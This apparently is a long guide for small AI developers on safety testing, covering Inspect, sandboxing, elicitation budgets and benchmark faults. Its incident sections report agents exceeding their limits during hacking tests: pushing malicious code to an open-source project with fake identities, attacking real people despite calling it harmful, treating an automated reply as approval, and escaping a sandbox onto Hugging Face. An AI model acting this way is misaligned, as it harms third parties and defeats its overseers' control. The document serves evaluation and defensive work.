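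For an open-weight model, the threat model should include an attacker who has removed the refusals. Mai and colleagues tested two models with their refusals removed, and 22.5% of those models' answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately, compared with 5.6% across all the models. In Moonshot's test of Kimi K2, all 47 plugins measured how the model behaved with its refusals in place, so even the perfect score on basic Criminal prompts is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

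The models also differ in cost. At advertised prices, one long attack run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far. But in the six-step method, lower costs mean more attempts, so a weaker model that costs a seventieth as much as Opus could still do more total damage in a crime where most attempts fail anyway.

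Some threats are less important for a developer that only publishes weights, because it has no user sessions that could leak personal data and no hidden instructions for an attacker to extract. The companies that build products on the model have to deal with those threats. Threat modelling therefore lets the developer drop some of Promptfoo's tests and spend the effort on the ones that matter for its kind of release.

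A small developer could also object that the six-step method measures a model's risk against a world with no AI at all, when criminals can already download models without refusals. If a new model gives them nothing better, its release adds little harm, and the developer could reasonably do much less testing. For fraud, this seems right for many small models. But the developer can only find out whether its model is more useful to criminals than those already available by removing the model's refusals and testing it.

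## Setting up the tests and running them safely

Once a developer has chosen its tests, it needs software to run them, record the results and keep the tested model away from real systems. Free tools supply most of that software, and the case for relying on them is stronger here than at any other step of safety testing.

### What Inspect does and what it leaves to the user

Users of Inspect can choose ready-made tasks, answer-collecting code and graders or write their own, as AISI's *Tutorial* shows. Inspect does nearly all the surrounding work:

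- It connects to the model. The user changes a few words of a command to switch from one company's model to another's, or to a model on the developer's own machines, as the UK AI Security Institute shows in Inspect's documentation. An open-weight developer can therefore test its weights before anyone else has them.
- It runs many tests on many models in parallel and, after an interruption, picks up where it stopped.
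- It caps the time, money, messages and tokens (the chunks of text that models process) that a run may use.
- It applies the user's rules for approving an agent's commands.
- It shows its logs in a browser and turns them into tables for analysis.

The user still has to load the data correctly. HellaSwag, a public test of common sense, shows the model the start of a scene and several ways it might continue. The published data gives the correct continuation as a number, counting from 0, but Inspect needs a letter. The tutorial therefore includes a line of code that turns 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. A user who copied that line for a dataset that counts from 1 would shift the target answers by one letter, and a model that answered well could get a very low score.

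Inspect had a similar fault. Blank answer options could shift the letters, and the software now rejects them, according to AISI's changelog. Everyone who updates Inspect gets the fix, whereas a developer with its own framework would have had to find the fault alone.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

Serious testing also needs machinery around the framework. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook, which divides the whole system into five layers:

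- Evaluate is the testing framework. AISI supplies this as code, in the form of Inspect and Inspect Evals.
- Isolate keeps agents away from real systems. AISI supplies both code and advice.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control the spending.
- Run is the platform a researcher works from, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
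- Scale is the supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models.

AISI offers links to open-source code "where it exists", but it does not name any program of its own for the Connect, Run or Scale layers in its announcement. A small team should expect mainly advice on those layers.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the code and advice for the Isolate layer. The code consists of three add-ons for Inspect. The first uses Docker Compose to set up sandboxes of several containers, which are lightweight isolated environments that share a computer. The second uses Kubernetes to run larger environments and start or stop containers as needed. The third uses Proxmox to put the agent in a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, for stronger isolation in high-risk tests. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the agent's code runs separately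 from the program that controls the test.

The advice is a protocol for deciding how strictly to isolate the agent. It covers which tools the agent gets, how hard it would be for the agent to break into the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. AISI expects a senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead to make these decisions for each test. In a five-person company, one engineer may have to do both jobs.

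Small teams probably need the last three layers least. A company that tests one mid-sized model can rent a machine and set a spending limit on its account with a model provider. Such a company would struggle most to write the layers that AISI gives away as code. Still, someone has to maintain whatever platform it uses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's own engineering and security staff took part in a two-week exercise to find wrong settings in its cloud systems.

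### What adoption by specialists shows

Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months before it gave up its own framework. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying a model's inner workings. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built an open-source cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, said in a talk that AISI used it for nearly all its automated evaluations and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted it, according to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

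This is good evidence that the software works and saves time. Organisations that could build their own framework looked closely at Inspect and chose it, and a small team benefits from their scrutiny without having to repeat it. A team that starts without a framework might save even more time.

Adoption by specialists is weak evidence that a team without them would use Inspect well. Apollo could judge Inspect because it had another framework for comparison and staff who knew what a sandbox has to prevent. AISI also helped Apollo, METR and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation adopt its sandboxes. Newcomers would probably need even more help, which AISI cannot give personally to every small company that downloads Inspect.

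### What the maintainers of Inspect Evals learned

The more than 200 ready-made tests in Inspect Evals also save users the work of faithfully reproducing published tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports on eight months of maintaining the library, when it had about 70 tests. It found that judging the quality of a published test takes careful analysis and often knowledge of its subject. The original tests often had poorly documented methods, and some had bugs in their code.

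The maintainers therefore check contributions in several ways. Volunteers in their organised groups submit a plan for review before they write code, and work in pairs to check each other's results. Automatic checks catch basic software errors. Someone also reads the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. These checks matter a lot for safety tests, because a broken tool makes a model look weaker than it is. If an agent fails a hacking task because the test gave it a faulty command line, a careless reader may conclude that the model is harmless.

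The maintainers also run a leading model on part of the test and compare its score with the published one. They investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, often because the original authors did not report settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

This comparison is useful, but it is rough because contributors often save money by using only $100 worth of model calls or 10–20% of the questions. If a model's true score is 70% and a contributor tries 100 questions, chance alone will put the result more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time, even if the software is perfect. Reducing that to one time in 20 would take about 320 questions.

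A developer that runs these tests unchanged benefits from all this checking without having to do it. If it alters a test, for instance by translating it into Arabic, it has no published score to compare with and must do the checking itself. It also needs someone who can tell whether the Arabic questions are still good. Abbas and colleagues add that a fault in a shared test can spread to everyone who uses it, so a small team cannot assume the library is free of errors.

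### What a small team saves and still pays

The following estimate is for a five-person company that runs ten tests on each of four releases a year. In eight of the tests the model answers questions, and in the other two it acts as an agent. The prices and hours are assumptions, although the experiences of Apollo and the Inspect Evals volunteers suggest roughly how much work it takes to build the tests.

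- Staff time costs $100 an hour, and a working week is 40 hours.
- Without free tools, one engineer needs 12 weeks to build a basic framework with a sandbox. Reproducing each published test takes another 50 hours. The Inspect Evals volunteers had five weeks, so this assumes that each produced one test and worked ten hours a week.
- With free tools, the engineer needs one week to learn Inspect, one week to set up the sandbox and four hours to set up each test.
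- For each release, staff spend 20 hours reading 100 transcripts and 8 hours rechecking the tests after software updates.
- A commercial model grades the question tests. Eight tests with 500 questions each, repeated three times, produce 12,000 answers per release. For each answer, the grader reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, grading costs $90.
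- The company hosts its own model on eight rented graphics processors for 72 hours per release. At $3 an hour each, this costs $1,728.

| First-year cost | Built from scratch | With free tools |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and sandbox | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| Setting up ten tests | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Staff time for four releases | $11,200 | $11,200 |
| Grading for four releases | $360 | $360 |
| Hosting for four releases | $6,912 | $6,912 |
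| Total | $116,472 | $30,472 |

On these assumptions, free tools save the company about $86,000, or three-quarters of the cost. Most of the remaining $30,000 is staff time. Hosting would cost much more if the model were very large or each agent task had a bigger computing budget.

The saving depends heavily on how long the building work takes. If each published test took 25 hours to reproduce instead of 50, the saving would fall to $61,000. AI coding agents could reduce it to about $7,600 if they did four-fifths of the building work and none of the setting up. The main reason to use the free tools would then be that other people had already checked them.

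The table leaves out the costs of choosing which harms to test for and deciding what to do about a bad result, since free tools do not remove those costs. It also leaves out the cost of having someone watch the agents while they run.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI learned in July 2026 how much that last omission can matter. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It tested seven models on them in 122 total runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block hacking.

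In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

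Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere, because most of them were part of one long effort and later agents reused things that an earlier one had left online.

The activity began on Saturday 25 July. The following Tuesday morning, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, because the institute had no monitoring built to watch the test itself. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automatic scans and expert reading,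 and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, so none of them broke out of its sandbox. The institute had judged that risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe there was no permitted way to solve the task. In other runs, agents with correct instructions still exceeded the limits they had been given.

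AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, in October, announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had made three changes:

- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of allowing by default.
- Live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions while a test runs.
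- A review of how it designs tests, including checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports criticism that AISI made an obvious mistake in allowing open internet access, particularly after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The criticism is fair, but AISI says the same configuration had been common practice among testers of leading models, so a small team that followed the experts would have made the same mistake.

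### Telling the model to stay in bounds

The easiest precaution is to write the limits into the prompt. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, so a small team might conclude that a clearer instruction would have prevented the incident.

Later tests suggest it might not have been enough. In one follow-up, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out anyway.

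AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with no live targets, again with the filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to prohibit them. AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

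GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A developer could easily write a similar reply to keep a long test running. Inspect can send whatever reply the user writes, but the user has to consider how an agent might interpret it.

### Incidents at other organisations

Specialists elsewhere made simpler mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a wrong setting left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests, gives its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one previously disclosed case, its staff invented a company name for a test and mistakenly believed that it matched no real organisation.

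In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* separates these two kinds of failure but concludes from both that instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure. Careful settings would prevent many errors like those Anthropic disclosed, but preventing an escape takes a sandbox that the agent cannot defeat, and building one becomes harder as models improve.

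A sandbox can reveal information to an agent even when it keeps the agent contained. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Meta, Google and Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by AI agents, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot releases open-weight models, so the problem extends beyond the leading American laboratories and government testers.

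### What the incidents mean for a team without specialists

These incidents weaken the case for in-house expertise in one respect. AISI left the internet open for too long even though it had published the sandboxing advice that other testers use. Several of the mistakes were ordinary, such as an open connection, an unchecked name and a badly written prompt. A free tool could help prevent some of these for all its users, for example by blocking internet access unless the user gives a reason to allow it. Public guidance can help too. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for cases in which a highly capable agent exceeds its limits without anyone telling it to.

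But experts also ended the AISI incident quickly. Security staff noticed the unusual traffic, people who understood the test could read the agent's record within minutes, and someone had the authority to stop everything. Inspect provides none of that. If a small company started the same test on a Friday evening, it might not find out until Monday or until a stranger complained. It could also have trouble working out which actions had been real, whom to warn and what to clean up.

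A small company is less likely to face such an incident for now, because its models are usually weaker than Mythos 5. That protection will shrink as open-weight models improve. Open-weight developers also cannot rely on filters once a model is downloaded. AISI stressed that it had tested models with their developers' filters off, which the public cannot normally do, but those conditions are close to ordinary use for a downloaded open-weight model.

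The simplest protection for a small team is to keep agents off the internet entirely. This removes the route that AISI's agents used, but it makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that cannot download a tool it needs may fail a task that it would complete for a real attacker. Question-and-answer tests need no sandbox because the model only writes text, so a team without specialists can run them safely today with free tools.

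## Finding out what a model can do at its best

A developer can choose sensible tests, run them safely and still get a score far below what its model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On a public test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. In a new scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and 100% when allowed several.

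A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the test was weak. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a score as a lower bound on ability. This is a serious problem for safety tests, because developers treat a low score as a reason to release the model.

### Six ways to raise a score

Testers have six main levers for elicitation:

- Prompts. The tester can tell the model to plan first, or to split the task into parts.
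- Tools. A model that can only write text may fail a hacking task that it would pass with a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access.
- The scaffold. A better one might summarise earlier work so that the model does not lose track, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's plans.
- The number of attempts. The tester can run the task again from the start, or let the model submit a new answer after a wrong one.
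- The computing budget. This is usually a cap on tokens, and it decides how long the model can keep working.
- Further training. The tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, on examples of the skill in question.

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

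Free frameworks help with the first five levers. Further training is harder to supply because someone has to collect good examples of the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this is impossible for skills people don't yet have.

How much effort to put into each method depends on the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists fine-tuning, groups of agents, prompt optimisation and tools, and bases the effort on the resources of the attackers the developer is concerned about. The assessors gave the policy 75% on this point. They wanted more detail on what resources the developer assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. A small company with a similar policy would have to answer the same questions.

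### AISI's protocol, step by step

AISI wrote its protocol as a checklist for its own researchers. It groups the advice under scientific rigour, shared records and craft. The steps below are in the order a small team would probably need them. The example is an invented company that has 60 practice tasks and wants to know how well its model can hack.

1. Set a baseline. The company runs the model with its ordinary prompt and tools, and the model succeeds 10% of the time. Without this figure, nobody could say whether a later change had helped.
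2. Choose the analysis in advance. The team writes down what it will compare, such as success on the same tasks with and without a new prompt. A team that decides afterwards can pick whichever comparison looks best.
3. Run a pilot. A few tasks show whether the experiment works before the company pays for all of it.
4. Keep the tuning tasks apart from the final ones. The company adjusts its prompts on 20 tasks and saves the other 40 for the score. If it tuned on all 60, it might write hints that fit only those tasks and get a score that is too high. The two sets also need to be alike, since a prompt tuned on website puzzles may do nothing for code-breaking.
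5. Fix gross failures. Perhaps the model writes sensible commands in a format that the scaffold does not recognise, so none of them run.
6. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold. AISI wants its researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, including asking the model to reason in writing before it acts.
7. Record the results in a standard format, including the changes that did nothing, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

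Software could enforce much of this by storing the baseline, holding back the final tasks and logging every experiment. Steps 5 and 6 need someone to notice when a failure is the scaffold's fault, think of a better prompt, and decide when further effort is no longer worthwhile. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that will change, and it has a working group to coordinate them. A five-person company that downloads the checklist won't have such a group.

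The international network NAAIMES (2026) has published a best-practice document that also covers elicitation experiments, which shows that experts can write down a good deal of what they know about this work. But the network wrote the document for third-party evaluators, who already specialise in testing.

### What bigger computing budgets revealed

Among the factors that affect how well a model performs on a test, the computing budget has the best recent evidence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, covers up to 12 leading models and seven benchmarks. It tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also included earlier AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other.

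The team used Inspect and gave all six models the same simple scaffold, with no tuning for particular benchmarks. It made three changes to normal practice. It raised the token cap to between 5 million and 30 million per run, 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended if it kept giving the same one. Each model attempted each task five times without feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times with that feedback from the software.

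The team counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. On most benchmarks, success rates were lower when the team counted only the first or last answer. Accepting any correct answer makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but less sense for medical advice, where a patient may not know which of several answers to believe.

These were the average gains from raising the budget beyond the typical published one, in points out of 100:

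| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
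| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The two software gains look small partly because the team measured them from the top of the typical budget range. Someone who copied a budget from the bottom of that range would miss much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, reports that performance on the software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

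The hacking results are the most relevant to safety. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. The other hacking benchmark, The Last Ones, is the 32-step network attack that AISI also used to compare open and closed models. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI explains why small token budgets hide the most worrying abilities. It compared the tokens agents needed with the time a skilled person would take on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use rose with task length, from thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's task. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The relationship between tokens and time is loose, though, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

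A model's token budget can greatly change its headline result. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For one recent model, this estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million.

Extra tokens helped, and so did letting the models submit more than one answer, which raised success on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the further answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without that feedback.

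McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On HealthBench, splitting the budget raised the share of questions with an above-median answer from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, it raised the success rate by only about three points on average, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse. A default of ten short runs would therefore have helped with some models and tasks but understated ability in others.

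### A pass at 2 million tokens and a fail at 50 million

AISI had already studied hacking tasks with the testing company Irregular and published the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Many older models stalled early, so a larger token budget mostly led to longer failed attempts. This began to change in late 2025, when newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

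This can change a release decision. Suppose that a company will delay a release if its model succeeds in at least 20% of runs on a set of hard hacking tasks. It has 40 tasks and makes five runs at each, or 200 in all. These figures are invented. For the success rates, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That pair is an illustration and not a measurement, but AISI did measure the pattern behind it, which is that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points:

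| Tokens per run | Success rate | Result under the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Release |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Release |
| 20 million | 23% | Delay |
| 50 million | 30% | Delay |

The model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped testing at 2 million would think the model was well below it. A company that stopped at 10 million would see 35 successes in 200 runs (17.5%) and narrowly pass the model, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 23%. The true uncertainty is larger, because repeated runs at one task are not independent.

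Many companies can afford the bigger test. AISI spent about $10 on an average run with the 50-million-token cap and less than $60 on the most expensive, so 200 average runs would cost about $2,000. The test with the 2-million-token cap would cost a few hundred dollars at most if the price is proportional to the number of tokens. A company that hosts its own model would pay for processor time instead, and its bill could rise a lot because 200 runs with the larger cap could use as many as 10 billion tokens.

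It would have to pay for the large test only once. If the software notes how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, then one set of runs at the highest cap gives the success rate at every lower cap too. Write S(t) for the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens. McFadyen and colleagues check whether the curve is still rising at the cap, B, by calculating:

(S(B) − S(B/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

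The result is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. In the example it is 5.4 ÷ 0.301, or about 18. The team treats anything below 1 as nearly flat, so even 50 million tokens would not have been enough to find this model's limit.

Irregular proposes a second measure, the cost per success. In the example, $2,000 buys 60 successes at about $33 each. Cost per success is high at small budgets, because hardly any run succeeds, and it rises again at very large ones, because the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it may not show the model's limit, because an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target could reasonably spend more.

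### What researchers with access report

Academic research offers a rough check on whether good tools are enough to give a developer without specialists good settings, since researchers have had access to capable models and free frameworks for years. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract the details and checked its work against human coding on a sample. They could analyse the full text of 4,766 papers.

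Many leading models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem at length before answering. Turning it off can lower a score considerably. Of the 524 full-text articles on models with such a mode, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. More papers, 71.9%, described their approach to prompts. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) gave every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

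Small losses from several settings can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine nine settings, each slightly worse than it could be. If each keeps 95% of the model's performance, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. If each keeps 90%, it shows 39%. They note that this is a simplification, because real settings interact and can partly make up for one another. Still, a test without any obvious mistake could badly underestimate what a model can do.

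The audit is moderate evidence that access does not lead to good practice. It measures only what authors reported, and some may have chosen good settings without mentioning them. Many probably wanted to know how a model performs in ordinary use, which is a reasonable aim but different from finding out how dangerous it could be. The cost of the best models may also have limited what some could try.

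Specialists don't always do better at reporting. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the study's five main benchmarks, including documents from leading laboratories and well-known leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 (69%). A small developer that wants to copy an expert's settings will often find them unpublished.

### What a free tool can package

McFadyen and colleagues' study is encouraging for the tools because its methods were simple. It used one scaffold for all six models and summarised old history with Inspect's default feature. A developer could copy the approach by raising the token cap, switching on the summaries and allowing more than one answer. The tool could also draw the curve, calculate the growth at the cap and warn the user if the score was still rising. This would probably have prevented the mistake in the hacking example.

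The free tool could also suggest a starting budget based on how long each task would take a person. All of this is routine work that good default settings can handle for thousands of users at once, without a safety specialist at each company.

Judging whether a curve has really flattened is harder to automate, for several reasons:

- Chance. In a test with 200 runs, one success in the second half of the budget adds half a percentage point, which works out at a growth rate of about 1.7. With no such success, the rate is zero. The verdict on the curve can therefore turn on a single run.
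- Limits in the set-up. A run may stop improving because it hit a time limit or lost track of its earlier work, and a user may take this for the limit of the model.
- The other levers. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, yet ten separate runs helped a great deal. A user who looked only at the token curve would have thought that there was nothing left to find.

On The Last Ones, the performance of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off, but probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. Someone has to look at the runs to tell which explanation applies and to rule out cheating. AISI itself is still working out what it calls "minimum informative budgets".

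A scaffold that suits one model may hold back its successor, as the short FrontierMath runs did. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A default set-up cannot show whether the new model is weaker at those tasks or the set-up suits it badly. This problem may affect small developers more than large ones, because tool makers are likely to check their defaults on popular models first. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI post, notes that a pass rate alone does not show how much better a model could do with more engineering.

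Experts cannot solve this completely either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* (2026) that the developer may never find the best scaffold before release, because thousands of users will keep inventing new ones. They suggest the more modest goal of finding out what an attacker with given resources could get from the model in a given time. This is much easier for a small developer than finding the model's absolute limit, but it still requires someone who can say what resources a fraudster or a criminal gang could have.

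### Models far below the danger level

Many small developers could reply that their models are far from dangerous, so a rough test is enough. If a model would need to be ten times better to cause serious harm, missing a few percentage points hardly matters. AISI's results partly support this argument. In the work with Irregular, older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study stopped improving earlier than the others. A rough test therefore seems to miss less of a weaker model's ability.

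The margin has to be wide, though. GPT-4 Turbo's score looked harmless at 5% but rose to 100% with a new scaffold and more attempts. Goemans and colleagues describe a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, once researchers gave it a new method for using extra computing power. If elicitation can improve a model by up to as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, then a model is safely below the line only if one trained with twenty times the compute would be too. Even that margin may be too small if an attacker has rare, specialised data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which such data sets were worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, although few attackers would have them.

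A rough test also needs the right tasks to show that the margin is wide, and AISI's comparison with human working time helps in choosing them. If a model fails a day-long hacking task on 2 million tokens, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because even a strong model would probably run out of tokens. Failure on ten-minute tasks with the same budget is much stronger evidence, since such tasks should need well under a million. A developer that wants a cheap test should therefore use short, easy tasks.

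The developer can then run the same test, with the same scaffold and budget, on an older open-weight model that specialists have studied closely and found to be of little use to attackers. If its own model does clearly worse, the developer has a fair reason to stop there. A company without safety staff could do this with a free framework and a short guide. This is probably the step in elicitation where tools come closest to being enough.

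This shortcut does not work for every danger. It assumes that harm grows with ability, but Mai and colleagues did not find that pattern in their fraud tests. It can also fail for a model with specialised training, which may be strong at one thing despite being weak in general. A company that has trained a small model mainly on security data should not rely on the model's poor score in general knowledge.

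The margin also shrinks with time. Barnett and Thiergart warn against relying on a "safety buffer" between early warning signs and dangerous abilities, because the two may appear together. AISI found that the hacking ability of frontier models had grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Developers that judge their distance from danger by tests with small token budgets may therefore also misjudge how quickly that distance is shrinking. Developers of open-weight models must also leave room for whatever other people may later do to the model.

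## Deciding what the scores mean

A developer's runs might produce a 12% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Weak elicitation is one reason to doubt that score. Even after generous runs with a good scaffold, the score can be wrong because of faulty questions, an unreliable grader, a software problem or the model's own behavior. Some of these faults make a model look more capable than it is, but those that make it look less capable are more dangerous in a safety test.

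### Tasks that reject right answers

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 software problems, each taken from a real bug report. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having expert engineers review 1,699 problems from an older collection, with three engineers for each problem, and removing the faulty ones. Companies then routinely reported scores on it when they released new models.

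In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so working fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

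The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If those are unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which someone unaware of the faults could have read as a sign that models had nearly stopped improving.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the faults raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. Frontier models had reached a score of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. AISI also used SWE-Bench Pro as one of the five main benchmarks in its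 study of computing budgets, so a small developer would not have been alone in choosing it.

### Questions the model has seen before

OpenAI also checked whether models had been trained on the SWE-bench Verified problems. It had GPT-5 question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each problem to draw out anything they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. This helps explain how GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem left out. It knew the setting from the software's release notes.

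Such contamination raises scores, so in a hacking test it would cause a false alarm. In a refusal test, it could instead make an unsafe model look safe. A model trained on HarmBench's harmful requests, paired with refusals, might refuse all of them but still answer the same requests when reworded.

A developer that trained its model from scratch can search its training data for the test questions, but one that adapted another company's model usually cannot, because most companies keep their training data private. The second developer can still write new questions and see whether the score changes.

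### Faults in the set-up

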